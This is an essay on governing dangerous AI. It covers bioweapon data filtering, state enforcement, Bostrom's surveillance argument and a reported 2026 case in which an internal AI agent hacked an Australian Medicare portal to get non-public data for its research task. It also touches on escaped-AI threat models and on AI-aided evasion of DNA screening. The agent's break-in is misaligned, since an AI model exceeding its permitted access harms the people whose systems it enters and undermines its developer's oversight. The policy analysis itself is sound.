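Developers may be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered out texts useful for making biological weapons. The resulting model resisted 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the knowledge, though it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a question. Filtering would help more with biology, where the dangerous texts are a small part of the training data, than with hacking, because a model that writes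 good software has learned most of what it needs to attack software.

Open release also supports the case for many centres of power. It lets outside researchers look for faults, and lets small countries use AI without depending on a foreign company that could cut them off. A government considering a ban on publishing a model has to weigh these benefits against the harm that model could do. A ban seems right for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and it would have to hold in every country able to train such a model.

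### Cheap attacks and the state that refuses to police

Some attacks were getting cheaper before AI became capable. In 2016 a Canadian team spent about $100,000 rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. The team had years of experience with such viruses, and AI is dangerous here mainly because it could replace some of that experience. In The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency warns that hackers, including those working for foreign governments, are already using AI to attack networks.

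As costs fall, more people who cannot be deterred can afford to misuse AI, and stopping them beforehand means watching many others who have done nothing wrong. Some governments would refuse to do this. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let a single attacker start a pandemic that killed billions. A state might not monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent such an attack, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom calls such a state a "delinquent member of the international community". He says it might be admirably governed in other respects, but for other countries it would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

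States have long faced the question of how to deal with a delinquent state. In 1999 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Afghanistan's Taliban government for sheltering Osama bin Laden, but the Taliban did not give him up. After his followers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, an American-led force overthrew the Taliban. Other states used force only after the massacre, and only against a weak country. Nobody could invade a delinquent nuclear power that way. Bostrom's example is also uncomfortable because the complaint against the delinquent may be that it is too free. An order that compelled every state to adopt close surveillance would lose much of the diversity that people hope to protect by rejecting a world government.

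### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. It had already failed to get such data from another Australian agency. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament.

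| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
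| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has disclosed the breach at the UN in New York | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the earlier attack on Hugging Face had led it to search billions of past runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

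The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and 29 more to report it, and Australian offices took another nine to pass the news upwards. Australia's own defences had not raised the alarm. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have saved at most 26 days. Shortening the 54-day delay would require monitoring agents while they run, which only the developer can do.

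### What one state could demand of a firm in another

Albanese said in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*), but Australia first obtained an apology. Altman declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in instead (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Kwon apologised, promised immediate notice of future breaches, said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and supported mandatory reporting.

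Canada had a similar experience. Months before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the suspect but did not alert the authorities. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that Canadian politicians summoned the company's leaders once this came out. OpenAI then wrote to Canadian ministers offering changes. In both countries, the company promised to do better only once the harm was done, and neither government had a rule that would have made the company act sooner.

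Australia now plans to write one. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could heavily penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their AI from doing harm. These are still only plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date.

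The proposed offence would fill a gap, because hacking laws usually require intent. In November, Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Britain has had an offence of this type for bribery since 2011. A company commits it if someone acting for the company pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offence also applies to foreign companies that do some of their business in Britain.

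That condition limits what Australia could demand. It can fine a company with customers, offices or data centres in Australia, and can threaten to shut it out. A developer with no presence there could ignore the fine, since American courts do not generally collect penalties for foreign governments. OpenAI had bargaining power too, because the Australian government wants American AI companies to invest. A small country with less to offer would have had less power to bargain.

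Australia could also have complained to the United States as the state responsible. It would have had to argue that Washington knew, or should have known, that the company's tests were unsafe. OpenAI's agents had also got into American government websites, so the officials Australia would be blaming were victims too. Preventing such incidents would require an agreement with the country where the developer works. Australia has joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to stay under human control, but Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* notes that the United States and China have not signed.

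### Firms that know more than governments

Only OpenAI could have discovered how the Medicare breach happened, because only OpenAI had the records. Developers are usually in this position. They know what their unreleased models can do, employ most of the people able to test them, and choose which accidents to investigate. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?", referring to people qualified to check the companies' work.

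Companies have rivalled governments before. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. Parliament always had legal power over the Company, and had been tightening its control since the 1770s. But it depended on the Company for information about places months away by sea, so it lacked the knowledge to use that power well. It took over the Company's territories in 1858, after a great rebellion forced it to act.

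AI developers have no armies, and their data centres need land, electricity and chips that governments can cut off. The US government has already shown that it can delay a model's release. But officials may not know when to use this power, or may use it on the advice of the company they are supposed to restrain. Governments can reduce this knowledge gap by paying for their own testers and protecting staff who report problems. If developers increasingly use their best models to do their own research, however, the gap could widen faster than agencies can hire people to close it.

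### Good defences or near-perfect enforcement

Supporters of the present order reply that nobody needs to catch every attacker. Several ordinary, imperfect barriers can together make successful attacks very rare, and good defences reduce the damage when one gets through. Defenders also have the same AI tools as attackers, which is how researchers found serious flaws in a popular programming language in October 2026. Australian agencies took several websites down to repair them.

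Biology offers several such barriers. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that people don't need their own machines. Suppliers already screen orders, but in 2025 Microsoft scientists and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software missed many of them. After a fix, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

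Suppose 100 people worldwide try to release a catastrophic pathogen each year, and each has to get past a licensed AI model's refusals, a DNA supplier's screening, and the police. If each barrier independently stops 90 per cent of attempts, one in a thousand succeeds, or about one catastrophe every ten years. If each stops 97.8 per cent, the rate falls to about one every thousand years.

Those who think a world power is necessary can use the same example to support their view. If one of the 100 attackers lives in, or moves to, a country with none of the barriers, the expected number of catastrophes rises to about one a year, however careful the other countries are. When the danger depends on the least protected country, the average quality of enforcement hardly matters.

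The disagreement is therefore about which barriers an attacker can escape by crossing a border. Attackers can escape a country's police and licensing rules this way, but not screening by DNA suppliers, if there are few suppliers and all of them refuse suspicious orders from anywhere. Vaccines, clean indoor air and repaired software also protect people wherever the attack begins. Separate states have the best chance of restraining dangerous AI if they rely on protections that work across borders, but that chance falls as small DNA-making machines and freely copied models let attackers do without suppliers.

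A world government would remove safe havens, but it would not by itself make the police vigilant. Japan was a strong state with little crime, yet its police did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from building a sarin factory near Mount Fuji. To do much better, a world government would need something like the universal surveillance that Bostrom describes. He suggests that a government could build such a system in advance and leave most of it switched off until a danger appeared. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, because the system would already be in place for whoever came to power.

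### AI systems that are neither states nor subjects

The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the Medicare breach as perhaps the first time an advanced AI model hacked into a government's systems of its own accord. Kwon called it accidental and "not super sophisticated", and the agent seems to have been seeking data for its assignment. No foreign state or criminal had ordered it. The developer was within reach of the law, so someone could apologise and change the tests.

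An AI system that had escaped its developer would be outside both the order among states and the order under a sovereign, because it could not sign a treaty as a state does and would not fear prison as a subject does. Hobbes thought people could not make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept an offer. AI systems understand speech well enough, but nobody could tell whether an escaped system meant to keep its word, or find a penalty that would deter it.

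Governments could still act on the machines a dangerous AI ran on. The nearest precedent is Conficker, a program that spread by itself through millions of computers worldwide from late 2008. Infected machines looked for instructions at web addresses that changed daily, eventually choosing from 50,000 a day. Microsoft, security researchers and the bodies that register addresses in more than a hundred countries and domains worked together to block them. No government was in charge, and the program's makers never used most of the network. But the group could not clean the infected computers, and many stayed infected for years.

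The Conficker worm could not change its plan when its addresses stopped working, but a capable AI system might. It would look for computers whose owners were careless or whose governments were in conflict with others. It would need far more powerful machines than Conficker did, so defenders could search for those machines as long as running such a system takes large numbers of chips. A world government could order a shutdown everywhere at once, while separate governments would have to agree on one, but the world government would lose this advantage if the escaped system was the one it used to govern.

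Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, proposed in 2024 that governments make some AI systems subjects of the law by letting them own property, make contracts and sue. A system with something to lose, and with more to gain from trade than from conflict, would have a reason to obey the law. Like a self-enforcing agreement, this would work only while the system could not take what it wanted by force, and owning property would give it the means to become stronger.
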